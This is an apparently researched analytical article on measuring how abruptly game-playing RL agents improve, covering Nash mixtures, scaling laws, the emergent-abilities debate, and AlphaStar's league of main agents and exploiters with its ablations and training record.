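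However, the weights in the mixture can jump. In one of their examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A's results then gradually improve. Just before A and C become evenly matched, the mixture is half A and half C. Once A beats C, it beats everyone, and the mixture becomes all A. A chart of Nash weights over a training run can therefore show one agent abruptly replacing another after a tiny change in results.

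In their 2019 work on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues compare whole populations instead of single agents. Two populations, P and Q, each choose the blend of their members that does best against the other. The relative population performance is the average result between the two blends:

v(P, Q) = Σ p_i · q_j · A_ij

The sum runs over all pairs, p_i and q_j are the weights in the blends, and A_ij is the result of member i of P against member j of Q. When strength is fully ordered, the measure is the gap between the best member of P and the best member of Q. Adding agents to a population never lowers its score, so the measure is immune to cycling. But a population that keeps its saved copies will also never appear to get worse, even if its current agents have forgotten how to beat old opponents.

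In rock-paper-scissors, whether adding a move raises a population's score can depend on how its moves are blended. Against a population with all three moves, a population with only rock scores −1. Adding paper raises the score to −1/3, using the best blend of one third rock and two thirds paper, and adding scissors raises it to 0. Adding paper didn't help in the earlier double oracle example because the blend there had to be all paper, which was the best choice while scissors was still unknown.

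Relative population performance also misses some real differences. Two populations that each contain a balanced cycle score zero against each other, even if one wins its good match-ups much more reliably and would therefore do better against a player who only chose rock. The measure also takes a lot of computation because every agent has to play every other, which means about 400,000 pairings for the almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league.

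### Intrinsic performance

In games without an opponent, researchers usually report the average score, which can rise unevenly for reasons unrelated to learning. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards 1 point per enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so its learning curve bends upwards where points become easier to earn.

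One solution is to measure performance in computing power. Researchers train networks of many sizes in the same way, and define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least computation any of them needs to reach the agent's score. If the most efficient network needs 100 units of computation to match an agent, that agent's intrinsic performance is 100, whatever its score in points.

This makes the best achievable curve smooth by definition. Doubling the computation always doubles intrinsic performance if the network is the right size. If networks of every size suddenly learned to finish the level after about the same amount of computation, the score would jump, but intrinsic performance would rise only slightly.

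What the definition doesn't guarantee is that networks of other sizes also follow a regular pattern. Hilton and colleagues found that they roughly did, according to

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here, I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the game. The other symbols are positive constants fitted separately for each game (β follows from the two α values). Under this formula, a small network eventually stops improving however long it trains, and a large one is limited by how much it has played.

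Hilton and colleagues included a one-against-one version of Dota 2 among their tasks. They varied the width of the network from 8 to 4,096 units and trained for between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion interactions. The best network size grew with computation to the power of about 0.76, so with ten times the computation, the best network was nearly six times as large. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for StarPilot and two similar games, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for a task of labelling handwritten digits. They caution against relying on the precise values, partly because they took results from different points in the same runs instead of tuning a separate run for each amount of computation.

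Dota 2 also allowed a measure that isn't smooth by construction, because agents can play each other and receive TrueSkill ratings. When Hilton and colleagues put e^(−α_T·T) on the left of the formula, where T is TrueSkill and α_T another fitted constant, the formula still roughly held, so the best rating rose by a roughly constant amount each time computation doubled. TrueSkill stopped matching intrinsic performance at higher ratings, perhaps because the networks were nearing a ceiling.

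This study is the closest of these to OpenAI Five, and it is evidence against large jumps in the best achievable rating on that task. It is weaker evidence about individual runs, because the best curve takes the leading result from many network sizes and so hides a sudden gain in one run if another size has already reached that level. The fits also leave out the first 1/64 of training, and one-against-one play doesn't involve the teamwork of the full game.

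### Smooth ratings in newer experiments

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether ratings can predict the results of larger runs. The team used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with a series of levels to explore. Neither game has an opponent, so they had each pair of agents play the same 1,024 game instances, counted the higher score in each as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the wins.

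The ratings rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of computation, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. By the Elo formula, an agent beats one trained with a tenth of the computation in about 80% of comparisons. A line fitted to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations predicted the results at 10¹⁸ to within about 6 percentage points of win rate. At 10¹⁹, it overestimated the ratings by about 80 Elo points in both games. The average score was much worse for prediction, since it extrapolated poorly in StarPilot and didn't fit even the existing Craftax data well.

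Agents trained on Craftax also changed strategy. With little training, they earned most of their reward by fighting enemies. Between 10¹⁴ and 3×10¹⁴ operations, they learned to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward, and largely stopped fighting. A larger network was ahead of a smaller one before the change, behind it just after, and ahead again by 10¹⁵ operations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents reused capacity from the old skill for the new one, and that this favored the smaller network because it could play more games with the same computation.

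They take this as a sign that a smooth overall trend can hide irregular changes. But the change came before the range to which they fitted the Elo line, so the line can't show whether the rating stayed smooth through it. Each point on the line also averages ten completed runs, which could easily hide a jump during one of them.

### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about the same problem in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how the abilities are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly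 emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The model then scores p¹⁰. If p rises from 50% to 80%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%. A further rise half as large, to 95%, takes the score to 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also redrew published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. They acknowledged that some discontinuities might be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

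Later studies found changes that still appear under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error measure all began to improve at about the same point, once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted symbol. That measure is still demanding, because a single badly predicted symbol determines it.

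The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during single training runs. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Winning as a threshold

The argument applies quite directly to games. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the probability of passing a pass/fail test as P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score and τ is the pass mark. In a game, Z is one side's performance minus the other's, and the pass mark is zero. If Z is normally distributed, this is the formula that produced Rerun's win rates. A modest rise in rating therefore accounts for Rerun's change from 13% to 87% against one opponent, and the change gives no reason to think that learning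 had sped up.

But winning is the point of the game, while a rule that counts only perfect answers is often a researcher's choice. For a player rated 221, the difference between Rerun on day 13 and on day 20 is real and large. The win rate is more useful for predicting when an agent will beat a particular champion, and the rating is more useful for telling whether the agent is improving faster than before.

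Games also lack an independent continuous measure of strength. Researchers can directly read the probability that a language model gives to each symbol, but they have to infer an agent's strength from wins and losses, using an assumed curve and a particular pool of opponents. Quantities such as gold collected or units lost are continuous and easy to record, but they don't always track strength. For example, OpenAI's altered network won 55% of its games with about the same reward.

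Thresholds do not always make progress look more abrupt. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, ratings based entirely on win-or-lose comparisons rose more evenly than the average score, because the points in those games were unevenly spaced.

A sudden rise in rating is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. If Rerun had gained its 22 points in a few hours instead of a week, against many opponents of similar strength, the threshold could not explain the jump. Win rates against individual opponents help to identify the cause. An agent that suddenly does much better against one opponent, but no better against others with the same rating, has probably found a counter-strategy, while a simultaneous improvement against all of them is more likely to be general.

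## AlphaStar's league and what happened when parts were removed

How suddenly an agent changes its play depends partly on how suddenly its opponents change. In AlphaStar's league, fixed rules determined who played whom, when a saved copy joined the pool of opponents, and when a learner had to start again. DeepMind also trained smaller versions of the league without some components to measure how much each contributed.

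### Why the league has exploiters

DeepMind first tried fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against a mixture of all its earlier versions, but this didn't produce strong agents. DeepMind's explanation is that agents concentrate on the strategies that improve fastest and neglect others that might be good with enough practice, which resembles the exploration barriers described earlier. This affects defence too, because an agent has little reason to learn how to stop aircraft if no opponent uses them well.

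DeepMind's solution was to add agents that don't need to be good all-round players. It compares them to a friend who helps someone train by practising a particular strategy and exposing that person's flaws. In the league behind the December 2018 matches, DeepMind had encouraged variety differently, by giving agents individual goals such as beating a specific rival or building more of a certain unit.

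### Three kinds of learner

The twelve learners in the later league differed in which opponents they played, when the system saved copies of them, and whether it ever reset them to the imitation-trained network they started from.

Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play against the current main agents of all three races. Another 50% were prioritized matches against all the saved copies in the league. The remaining 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and saved main exploiters. If they had no trouble with any of these opponents, that 15% went to self-play as well. In DI-engine's open-source version of the league (*Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*), a similar check looks first for a saved main exploiter that the main agent beats less than 30% of the time, then for an old main agent that it beats less than 70% of the time. DeepMind's system saved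 a copy of each main agent every 2 billion steps and never reset the main agents.

**Main exploiters** played against the current main agents. An exploiter trained only by imitation would lose nearly all of these games and learn little, so it also played older copies of the main agents, particularly while its chance of beating the current ones was below 20%. The system saved a copy of the exploiter once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps. It then reset the exploiter, which had to start looking for a weakness again.

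**League exploiters** were trained to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They played prioritized matches against all the saved copies. The system saved a copy of a league exploiter once it beat every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps, and each time the exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset. Its strategies could have weaknesses of their own, because no main exploiter trained against league exploiters.

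Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours and 4 billion about 22. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the system reset main exploiters about once a day and league exploiters about once every two days. At 50,000 steps per second, the step limits alone would have produced about 1,000 saved copies in 44 days, slightly more than the almost 900 players that DeepMind reports. Most copies therefore probably entered the league because a learner had reached its step limit, rather than because an exploiter had reached the 70% mark early.

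A reset also changes an exploiter's play at once, without any learning, so a chart of the units it builds can show sudden breaks caused by the league's rules.

### Prioritized matches

Playing every saved copy equally often wastes many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beats. The league instead chose opponents according to how hard they were. If x_B is the chance that agent A beats saved copy B, A's next opponent is B with probability

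P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all the saved copies C that A could play. The default weighting was

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

This weight is zero for an opponent the agent always beats and largest for one it never beats. A higher p concentrates more matches on the hardest opponents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a small version of AlphaStar from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, which they describe in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*. The main agents in both mini-AlphaStar and DI-engine use a squared weighting (p = 2).

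A main agent might beat three saved opponents in 90%, 70% and 30% of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.7² = 0.49, so the hardest opponent gets 0.49/0.59, or 83%, of the prioritized matches. If an exploiter then joins and the main agent beats it in only 5% of games, the exploiter's weight is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, more than the other three combined. The last column of the table shows the shares after the main agent has learned to beat the exploiter in 90% of games, if its other results stay the same.

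| Opponent | Main agent's win rate | Share before the exploiter joins | Share just after | Share once the agent has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy copy | 90% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Middling copy | 70% | 15% | 6% | 15% |
| Hard copy | 30% | 83% | 33% | 82% |
| New exploiter | 5%, later 90% | – | 60% | 2% |

The exploiter accounts for 60% of the prioritized matches as soon as the system has a good estimate of its results. That share falls to 30% when the main agent plays evenly against it, and eventually to 2% as the main agent learns to beat it.

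The system used a second weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), for main exploiters and struggling main agents. It favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. With the same four opponents, the new exploiter would get 9% of the matches, and the middling and hard copies 38% each. This keeps the learner from playing most of its games against an opponent that is still far too strong to learn from.

### A step in the training data

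A new exploiter can suddenly change the games a main agent trains on. The exploiter may spend most of a day developing an attack, but the main agent doesn't train against it until the system adds a saved copy, with the finished attack, to the pool of opponents.

The size of the step depends on the other opponents. Late in training, a main agent has hundreds of them. If it beats 400 saved copies in 90% of games each, their weights add up to 4, and a new exploiter that it beats in only 5% of games gets 18% of the prioritized matches. If it beats all 400 in 99% of games, the exploiter gets 96%. The step is therefore larger for an agent that beats its old opponents almost every time. With equal shares, the exploiter would get only one match in 401. Vinyals and colleagues similarly point out that an agent training against an even mixture could ignore rare but strong counter-strategies.

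A sudden change in the data can produce an abrupt strategy shift because it can immediately change the best reply. The shift isn't guaranteed, since the main agent may still be slow to take up a defence it almost never uses. Prioritized matches also make up only half of its games, although saved main exploiters can appear in the 15% set aside for problem opponents.

The step also distorts the win rate in training. In the example with three opponents, the main agent wins 37% of its prioritized matches before the exploiter joins and 18% just after, although its own play hasn't changed. Once it has learned to beat the exploiter in 90% of games, it wins 38%. On a chart, the win rate would fall and then return to almost where it began, even though the agent had become stronger.

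### Removing the exploiters

Repeating the full 44-day run once for each removed component would have been very expensive, so DeepMind used a simplified setup with one map, Kairos Junction, and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games. DeepMind limited the reinforcement learning to 10 billion steps, about 5% of what each learner did in the full run, or a little over two days at the full league's speed. By default, there were no exploiters, and the agents split their games equally between self-play and prioritized matches.

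DeepMind rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of opponents, playing 11,000 full games for each rating. The set included the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters that the full league produced for Protoss. It also included agents trained without exploiters to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as attacking early with defensive cannons or building aircraft early. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, StarCraft's "very easy" computer opponent 418, and the Elite bot 603.

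| Players in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Main exploiters added 153 Elo points and league exploiters another 131, for a total of 284. DeepMind gives two formulas for converting a rating difference d into a win rate, 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)) and Φ(d/400), and treats them as roughly equal. With a 284-point advantage, the stronger agent would win 67% of games under the first formula, 76% under the second and 84% under the usual chess formula.

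Relative population performance, which compares two leagues when each uses its best mix of players, rises in the same order. A score of 50% means the two leagues are evenly matched. Vinyals and colleagues give one percentage per league without naming the opposing league, so the order is more informative than the exact values. Some of the rise may come from adding the exploiters to the mix, even if the main agents stay the same.

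Together, the two measures are good evidence that exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit in this setup. It's less clear how much of the benefit came from the exploiters' particular roles, for three reasons.

- Exploiters need extra computation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this as a drawback of the design. In the full league, where every learner had the same hardware, exploiters used three quarters of it. The experiments don't show how strong the main agents would have become if DeepMind had spent that computation on them.
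- The test opponents included 20 league exploiters. A main agent that had trained against league exploiters may have been better prepared for them than for unfamiliar opponents in general.
- DeepMind added league exploiters only to a league that already had main exploiters. Without a test of league exploiters alone, nobody can tell whether each kind adds the same amount regardless of the other.

How hard an agent is to exploit also depends on the opponents it is tested against. According to Garisto (2019), Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought the finished AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

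### Closing the wall

Exploiters may have helped teach AlphaStar to block gaps in its defensive walls. StarCraft players often protect their base with a wall of buildings, leaving a gap for their own units. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, a journalist describes a match in which AlphaStar blocked such a gap with a single unit. Asked whether this came from the exploiters, Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, said it came from ordinary reinforcement learning but "especially" from the exploiters. An exploiter would be likely to slip through any hole in the wall.

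The league plausibly worked like this. A main exploiter finds that it can win by running through the gap, the system saves a copy of the exploiter, and the main agent faces the attack often until it learns to put a unit in the gap. This would barely change a count of the units the main agent builds. It might greatly improve results against opponents who attack early and make little difference against everyone else.

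However, the example is weak evidence. Vinyals was explaining the behaviour afterwards, and human players also block gaps in their walls, so the agent may have learned the idea by imitation. DeepMind could have tested the explanation by comparing how often main agents left the gap open after training with and without exploiters, or by checking whether agents began blocking the gap soon after an exploiter had attacked through it. It reported neither test.

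### Changing the matchmaking

In another set of experiments, DeepMind left out the exploiters and changed only how the main agents chose their opponents. To measure forgetting, it found the current agent's lowest win rate against any past version at many points during training, then averaged these rates over the run.

| Opponents | Elo | Average lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
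| All past versions equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by pure self-play were only 21 points weaker than those trained with the mixture, but they forgot much more. Agents that trained only against past versions forgot little but improved slowly. The mixture kept most of the advantages of both.

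The 46% average can reflect slow recent progress rather than frequent collapses against former selves, because a self-play agent that has barely changed since its last saved version will win about half its games against it. But the average can also hide short collapses. An agent whose lowest win rate was 60% for nearly three quarters of the run and 10% for the rest would average 46% too. Telling these cases apart would require the individual values over time.

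The short training run also contributed to the low ratings of the agents that played only past versions. Early in training, all the past versions are weak, while self-play always provides an opponent as strong as the agent. Self-play's advantage in learning speed may matter less after 44 days of training than after two.

### Removing the human data

The largest differences came from the human games. Besides the imitating network and the penalty for departing from its choices, DeepMind used summaries of individual human games. Each summary, which DeepMind calls z, lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game.

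During reinforcement learning, the system often gave a main agent a z from a randomly chosen human game and extra rewards for following it. The reward for the building order depended on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. The reward for the other items in z depended on how many entries differed. Each kind of extra reward was active with a probability of 25%. The main agents also practised without a z so that they could choose their own strategy, as they later did against people.

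Without any human data, the agent reached an Elo rating of only 149, well below the "very easy" bot. The network trained to imitate humans was rated 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point, with no further use of human data, raised the rating only to 1,020. Adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding z as well brought it to 1,540.

Of the 604 points that the agents gained over pure imitation, 520 came only after DeepMind added the penalty and z. This fits the earlier point that an agent needs a reason to keep practising strategies that aren't yet its best. As with the exploiters, DeepMind added the components in a fixed order, so the split between the penalty (380 points) and z (140 points) might have been different if z had come first.

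Human data could also make a strategy shift happen earlier without making it more gradual. In the earlier calculation of slow take-up, most of the delay came before the better strategy reached 1% of games. If human data keeps the strategy in 1% of games, it removes this delay, but the later rise is just as steep.

AlphaStar's networks trained to imitate human games could build every unit in the game and varied their play from one game to the next. When a main agent later begins to favour a certain unit, it may therefore be returning to something it learned from people. OpenAI Five started without human games, so its new strategies can't be explained this way.

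The agent trained without human data made almost no progress within 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning. This result doesn't show what a much longer run would have achieved, or whether the agent's rating would have stayed low for a long time and then risen suddenly.

### Limits on speed

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. To test the effect of this limit, it trained a new agent under each of several other limits. Agents with half the normal limit scored 1,536 points, about the same as the standard ones, and those with a tenth of it scored 1,145. But agents with twice the normal limit scored only 1,411, and those with no limit only 1,392.

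An agent without a limit can do everything a limited agent can, so it should be able to become at least as strong. Its lower rating therefore probably reflects what it learned in the available time. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it focused more on controlling individual units precisely and less on learning varied strategies.

Dario Wünsch, the professional player who worked with the team, gave Rock Paper Shotgun a similar account. He said the agents' style before the limits was "a little bit degenerate", and that they often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies very soon after DeepMind introduced the limits. If his recollection is right, the agents' strategies shifted quickly after the rules changed, and their pace of learning need not have changed.

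### Changing how the agents learn

Some experiments tested the learning method itself. In these, DeepMind trained each agent against a fixed mixture of the first ten league exploiters for Protoss, so that changing opponents would not affect the results, and measured its average win rate.

The largest effect came from the value function, which predicts the result of a game while it is still in progress. The agent learns by using this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. During training only, DeepMind let the value function see the opponent's units as well as the agent's own. Agents trained with this information won 82% of games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. This is probably because the result is hard to predict when the enemy army is hidden, so the agent can't easily tell whether it lost because of a bad decision or because the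 opponent was already ahead.

The rules for updating the network also affected the win rate. V-trace, a standard method that corrects for slightly older versions of the agent having played the games, gave a win rate of 49%. Updating the value function with TD(λ) instead raised it to 73%. The upgoing policy update (UPGO), which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, raised it to 82%.

UPGO gives more weight to stretches of play that go better than expected. It works backwards from the end of the game and calculates a return G for each step t:

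G_t = r_t + G_(t+1) if the next action was at least as good as average

G_t = r_t + V_(t+1) otherwise

Here r_t is the reward at that step and V_(t+1) is the value function's prediction at the next step. As long as the following actions are good, the agent gets credit for what actually happened. When a bad action follows, the prediction is used instead. Suppose an agent sends aircraft into an undefended base, which gives it an 80% chance of winning, and then loses the game through a blunder. Ordinary learning from the final result would count against the attack, but UPGO can still credit it for the strong position it created.

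This could help an agent keep a promising strategy that it doesn't yet carry out well. More generally, these results show that how quickly AlphaStar learned to beat a given set of opponents depended heavily on its learning method. The same change in opponents might lead an agent to shift strategy quickly with one method and hardly at all with another.

DeepMind also compared network designs before any reinforcement learning by measuring how often agents trained only to imitate people beat the Elite bot. The simplest design never won. Letting the network choose when to act next raised its win rate to 7%. Successively adding better ways to select units, relate them to one another and place them on the map raised it to 36%, 71% and 87%. In a separate comparison, agents that had to use a camera won 87% of games against the bot, while agents that could see without one won 96%. These experiments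 concern how well a network can copy human play, so they have little bearing on changes during the league.

### Missing evidence about suddenness

Nobody measured how sudden the changes were with and without exploiters. Nearly all the results give an agent's strength after training, and the measure of forgetting is an average over the whole run. A main agent that climbed steadily from 936 points to 1,824 would have the same final rating as one that stayed at 1,540 until the last few hours and then jumped to 1,824. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it is precise for that agent, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if DeepMind repeated the training.

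Exploiters could make a main agent's progress either more or less abrupt. Each one joins the main agent's opponents with a finished strategy, which can force the main agent to change quickly. Han and colleagues saw this kind of problem in their own, smaller league when they added strong exploiters with similar strategies too often, which caused a "sharp change" in the main agent's value. But exploiters can also reveal weaknesses early and one at a time. Without them, a main agent might keep several weaknesses for weeks and then have to fix them all together when another agent learned to exploit them.

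To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to train several leagues with exploiters and several without, save copies of the main agents about every hour, and rate every copy against the same opponents. They could then compare the largest gains over a few hours in the two groups and check whether those gains coincided with changes in strategy.

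## AlphaStar's training record

DeepMind published a detailed record of one league, the full 44-day run. It covers ratings for the saved copies, results against strategies from outside the league, changes in the Nash mixture, and the units the Protoss agents built.

### Ratings over 44 days

DeepMind matched all the saved players against one another and calculated their Elo ratings, with the Elite bot's rating set at zero. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents improved steadily for all three races.

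This analysis is better evidence than a win rate from training, because early and late copies faced the same opponents. Luck should also have had little effect, because the analysis used about 130 million games, or roughly 320 for each pair of players if DeepMind spread them evenly.

If every learner had run to its step limit before the system saved a copy, 57% of the players would have been league exploiters, 14% main exploiters and 29% main agents. A main agent's rating therefore depends heavily on how well it played against exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses.

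Copies of a main agent are about 11 hours apart, which limits the detail the curve can show. If an agent gained 1,000 points over the whole run, or about 10 per copy, a lasting gain of 100 points between two copies would probably stand out. But if the agent gained its usual 10 points in a single hour and nothing in the other ten, the curve would look the same as if it had improved smoothly. A collapse that the agent repaired before the next copy would not appear at all. AlphaStar took a step about every 0.37 seconds of play, so the 2 billion steps between copies correspond to roughly a million ten-minute games.

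The record is therefore good evidence against large, lasting jumps in the main agents' ratings, but weak evidence against small or brief ones. The claim of steady progress would be more precise if Vinyals and colleagues had reported the largest rating gain between neighbouring copies.

The record also comes from a single run. In a statement on replication, Vinyals and colleagues count the three races as three independent experiments, but the three main agents, one for each race, trained in the same league and played against one another. A sudden improvement in one immediately gave the other two a stronger opponent. Their curves therefore can't show how much the timing or size of a jump would vary if DeepMind trained the league again.

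### Why the main exploiters' ratings fell

While the main agents improved, the main exploiters' results got worse. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

The league's rules help explain the decline. The system reset each main exploiter after saving it, so none had more than about 22 hours to find a weakness. By the last week, new exploiters still had only that long, but their opponents had more than five weeks of training and were much stronger than those earlier exploiters had faced.

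The decline could therefore mean that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or that the exploiters no longer had enough time to find them. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, provides evidence for the second explanation. In their own version of AlphaStar's league, built at Tencent, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to counter the main agent. They suspect that searching the whole range of strategies from the imitation-trained starting point becomes too hard once the opponents are strong.

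DeepMind then added exploiters that each followed a particular human build order, and restarted some of them from the current main agent instead of from the network trained to imitate human players. After this, the main agent always had some evenly matched opponents. It evidently still had weaknesses that the earlier exploiters had missed.

After ten days, the main agent in the copied AlphaStar league won 70% of its games on average against players from both leagues, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. An agent can therefore have a good average win rate and still have a serious weakness. The exact figures may not apply to DeepMind's agents, because each learner in the copied league, running at 11,000 steps per second, trained for only about 5% as many steps as a learner in DeepMind's 44-day run.

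The exploiters' decline may also have made the main agents' late progress smoother. A saved exploiter gets a large share of the prioritized matches only if it often beats the main agent. If late exploiters rarely did, they would have caused fewer sudden changes in the main agents' training games.

### Strategies from outside the league

DeepMind also tested the main agents against the 17 agents it had trained to follow chosen strategies. These 17 never joined the league, so the main agents had not trained against them.

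The published caption seems to describe the result backwards. It defines the measure as the share of these 17 agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and says this share rose steadily, which would mean the main agents got worse. But the caption also calls the rise a sign of robustness, the chart's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", and the main text reports that the main agents did better over time. The measure is almost certainly the share of strategies that the main agents beat. The caption has the same wording in the manuscript that Vinyals and colleagues released.

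The measure counts a strategy as beaten once the main agent wins more than half of the games. Raising the win rate against one opponent from 45% to 55% can therefore add a whole strategy, or about 6 percentage points, but a further rise to 95% adds nothing. An agent that wins 55% of games in the long run also has about a 12% chance of missing the threshold through bad luck, by winning 80 or fewer of 160 games. A sharp rise on this chart would have been hard to interpret for these reasons. The rise was steady, which suggests that the main agents overcame the 17 strategies a few at a time.

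DeepMind's test doesn't show that AlphaStar's agents could handle the same 17 strategies when other opponents used them. One was a "cannon rush", an early attack in which a player builds defensive cannons near the enemy's base. Huang and colleagues report that strong human players easily beat the finished AlphaStar with this attack. The agents that used it in DeepMind's test had trained without exploiters and may have executed it less well.

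### The Nash mixture

At each point in the run, DeepMind calculated the Nash mixture of the players that existed by then. Most of the weight went to recent players. For example, player 40, a main agent, entered the mixture when the system saved it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it.

Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the training didn't cycle or go backwards, because old players would have regained weight if old strategies had kept becoming effective again.

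However, the mixture doesn't show how fast the agents improved. If each new copy beat every earlier player, the newest copy would always have all the weight, whether it won 51% of games or 99%. Slow progress and a series of large jumps could therefore produce identical charts.

Player 40 stayed in the Nash mixture for five days, during which about ten newer copies of each main agent joined the league. A player that beats all the others gets all the weight, so no newer player beat all the others while player 40 had any weight. Successive copies of the main agents must therefore have had somewhat different strengths, instead of each one replacing the last. Player 40's disappearance from the mixture needn't reflect a sudden change in any player's skill, because a tiny change in results can reduce a Nash weight to zero.

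### Changes in the units that agents built

DeepMind plotted the average number of each of 17 unit types that the Protoss agents built, leaving out workers. The main agents' mix of units changed gradually over the run, while the exploiters moved rapidly from one mix to another.

Part of this contrast comes from the league's rules, so it is less direct evidence that exploiters changed strategy abruptly than it appears. Every main exploiter was reset to the same starting network each time the system saved it, so neighbouring points on its chart come from separate attempts. They show that different attempts led to different strategies, not that one network switched quickly. The league exploiters are better evidence because they kept training the same network after a save three quarters of the time.

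DeepMind often rewarded the main agents for following human building plans, which may also have slowed their changes in strategy. An agent that has to keep practising hundreds of plans is less likely to abandon most of them in a day. Exploiters trained without such plans and could concentrate on a single attack.

Unit counts are only a rough guide to strategy. An agent that builds 10 Stalkers, a common Protoss ground unit, in every game has the same average as one that builds 20 in half its games and none in the rest. DeepMind also divided each count by that of the agent's most common unit. If an agent doubles its Stalkers from 10 to 20 and keeps building 5 Immortals, a heavier ground unit, the figure for Immortals falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The counts omit timing and position, so an early attack looks the same as a late one with the same army.

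### Three million cycles

The difference between main agents and exploiters is clearest in the league's payoff matrix, a table of every saved player's results against every other. Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters, but the exploiters' results against one another follow no such order.

DeepMind counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles in the table, meaning sets of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles include at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consist entirely of main agents. These cycles are very unlikely to be due to luck, because each pair played hundreds of games and evenly matched players would almost never reach 70% over that many.

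The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because far more groups of three include an exploiter. About 900 players can form 121 million groups. If 270 of the players were main agents, only about 3.2 million groups would consist of main agents alone. Roughly 1 in 40 of the groups with an exploiter forms a cycle, compared with about 1 in 16,000 of the groups without one. Cycles are therefore about 400 times as common when an exploiter is involved, rather than 15,000 times. (DeepMind's picture of the table shows only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, but the counts must cover all three races, because 300 players can form at most about 1.1 million cycles.)

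Training probably explains much of this difference. Prioritized matches trained each main agent to keep beating all the saved players, while main exploiters were not trained to beat earlier exploiters. The main agents' greater strength may also have contributed, since Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to become rarer near the highest skill levels of a game.

The count does not rule out mild cycles among main agents. Three copies that each beat the next in 60% of games would not be counted, because the threshold is 70%. Under DeepMind's two rating formulas, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 210 or 340 points, probably much more than a main agent gained in a day or two. Copies of a similar age could easily cycle without reaching the threshold, and player 40's stay in the mixture suggests that some did.

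### Where the abrupt changes happened

The most plausible reading is that abrupt strategy shifts happened mostly in the exploiters. An exploiter would settle on an unusual attack, and the main agents would learn to beat it while keeping most of their existing play. This fits the rapid changes in the units exploiters built, the many cycles among exploiters, and the main agents' steady ratings.

The claim about absorbing the shifts is less certain because it concerns cause and effect. To test it, DeepMind would have to compare when particular exploiters joined the league with how the main agents' play changed over the next few hours. The published charts make this difficult because they plot ratings against training days but unit counts against the number of players in the league.

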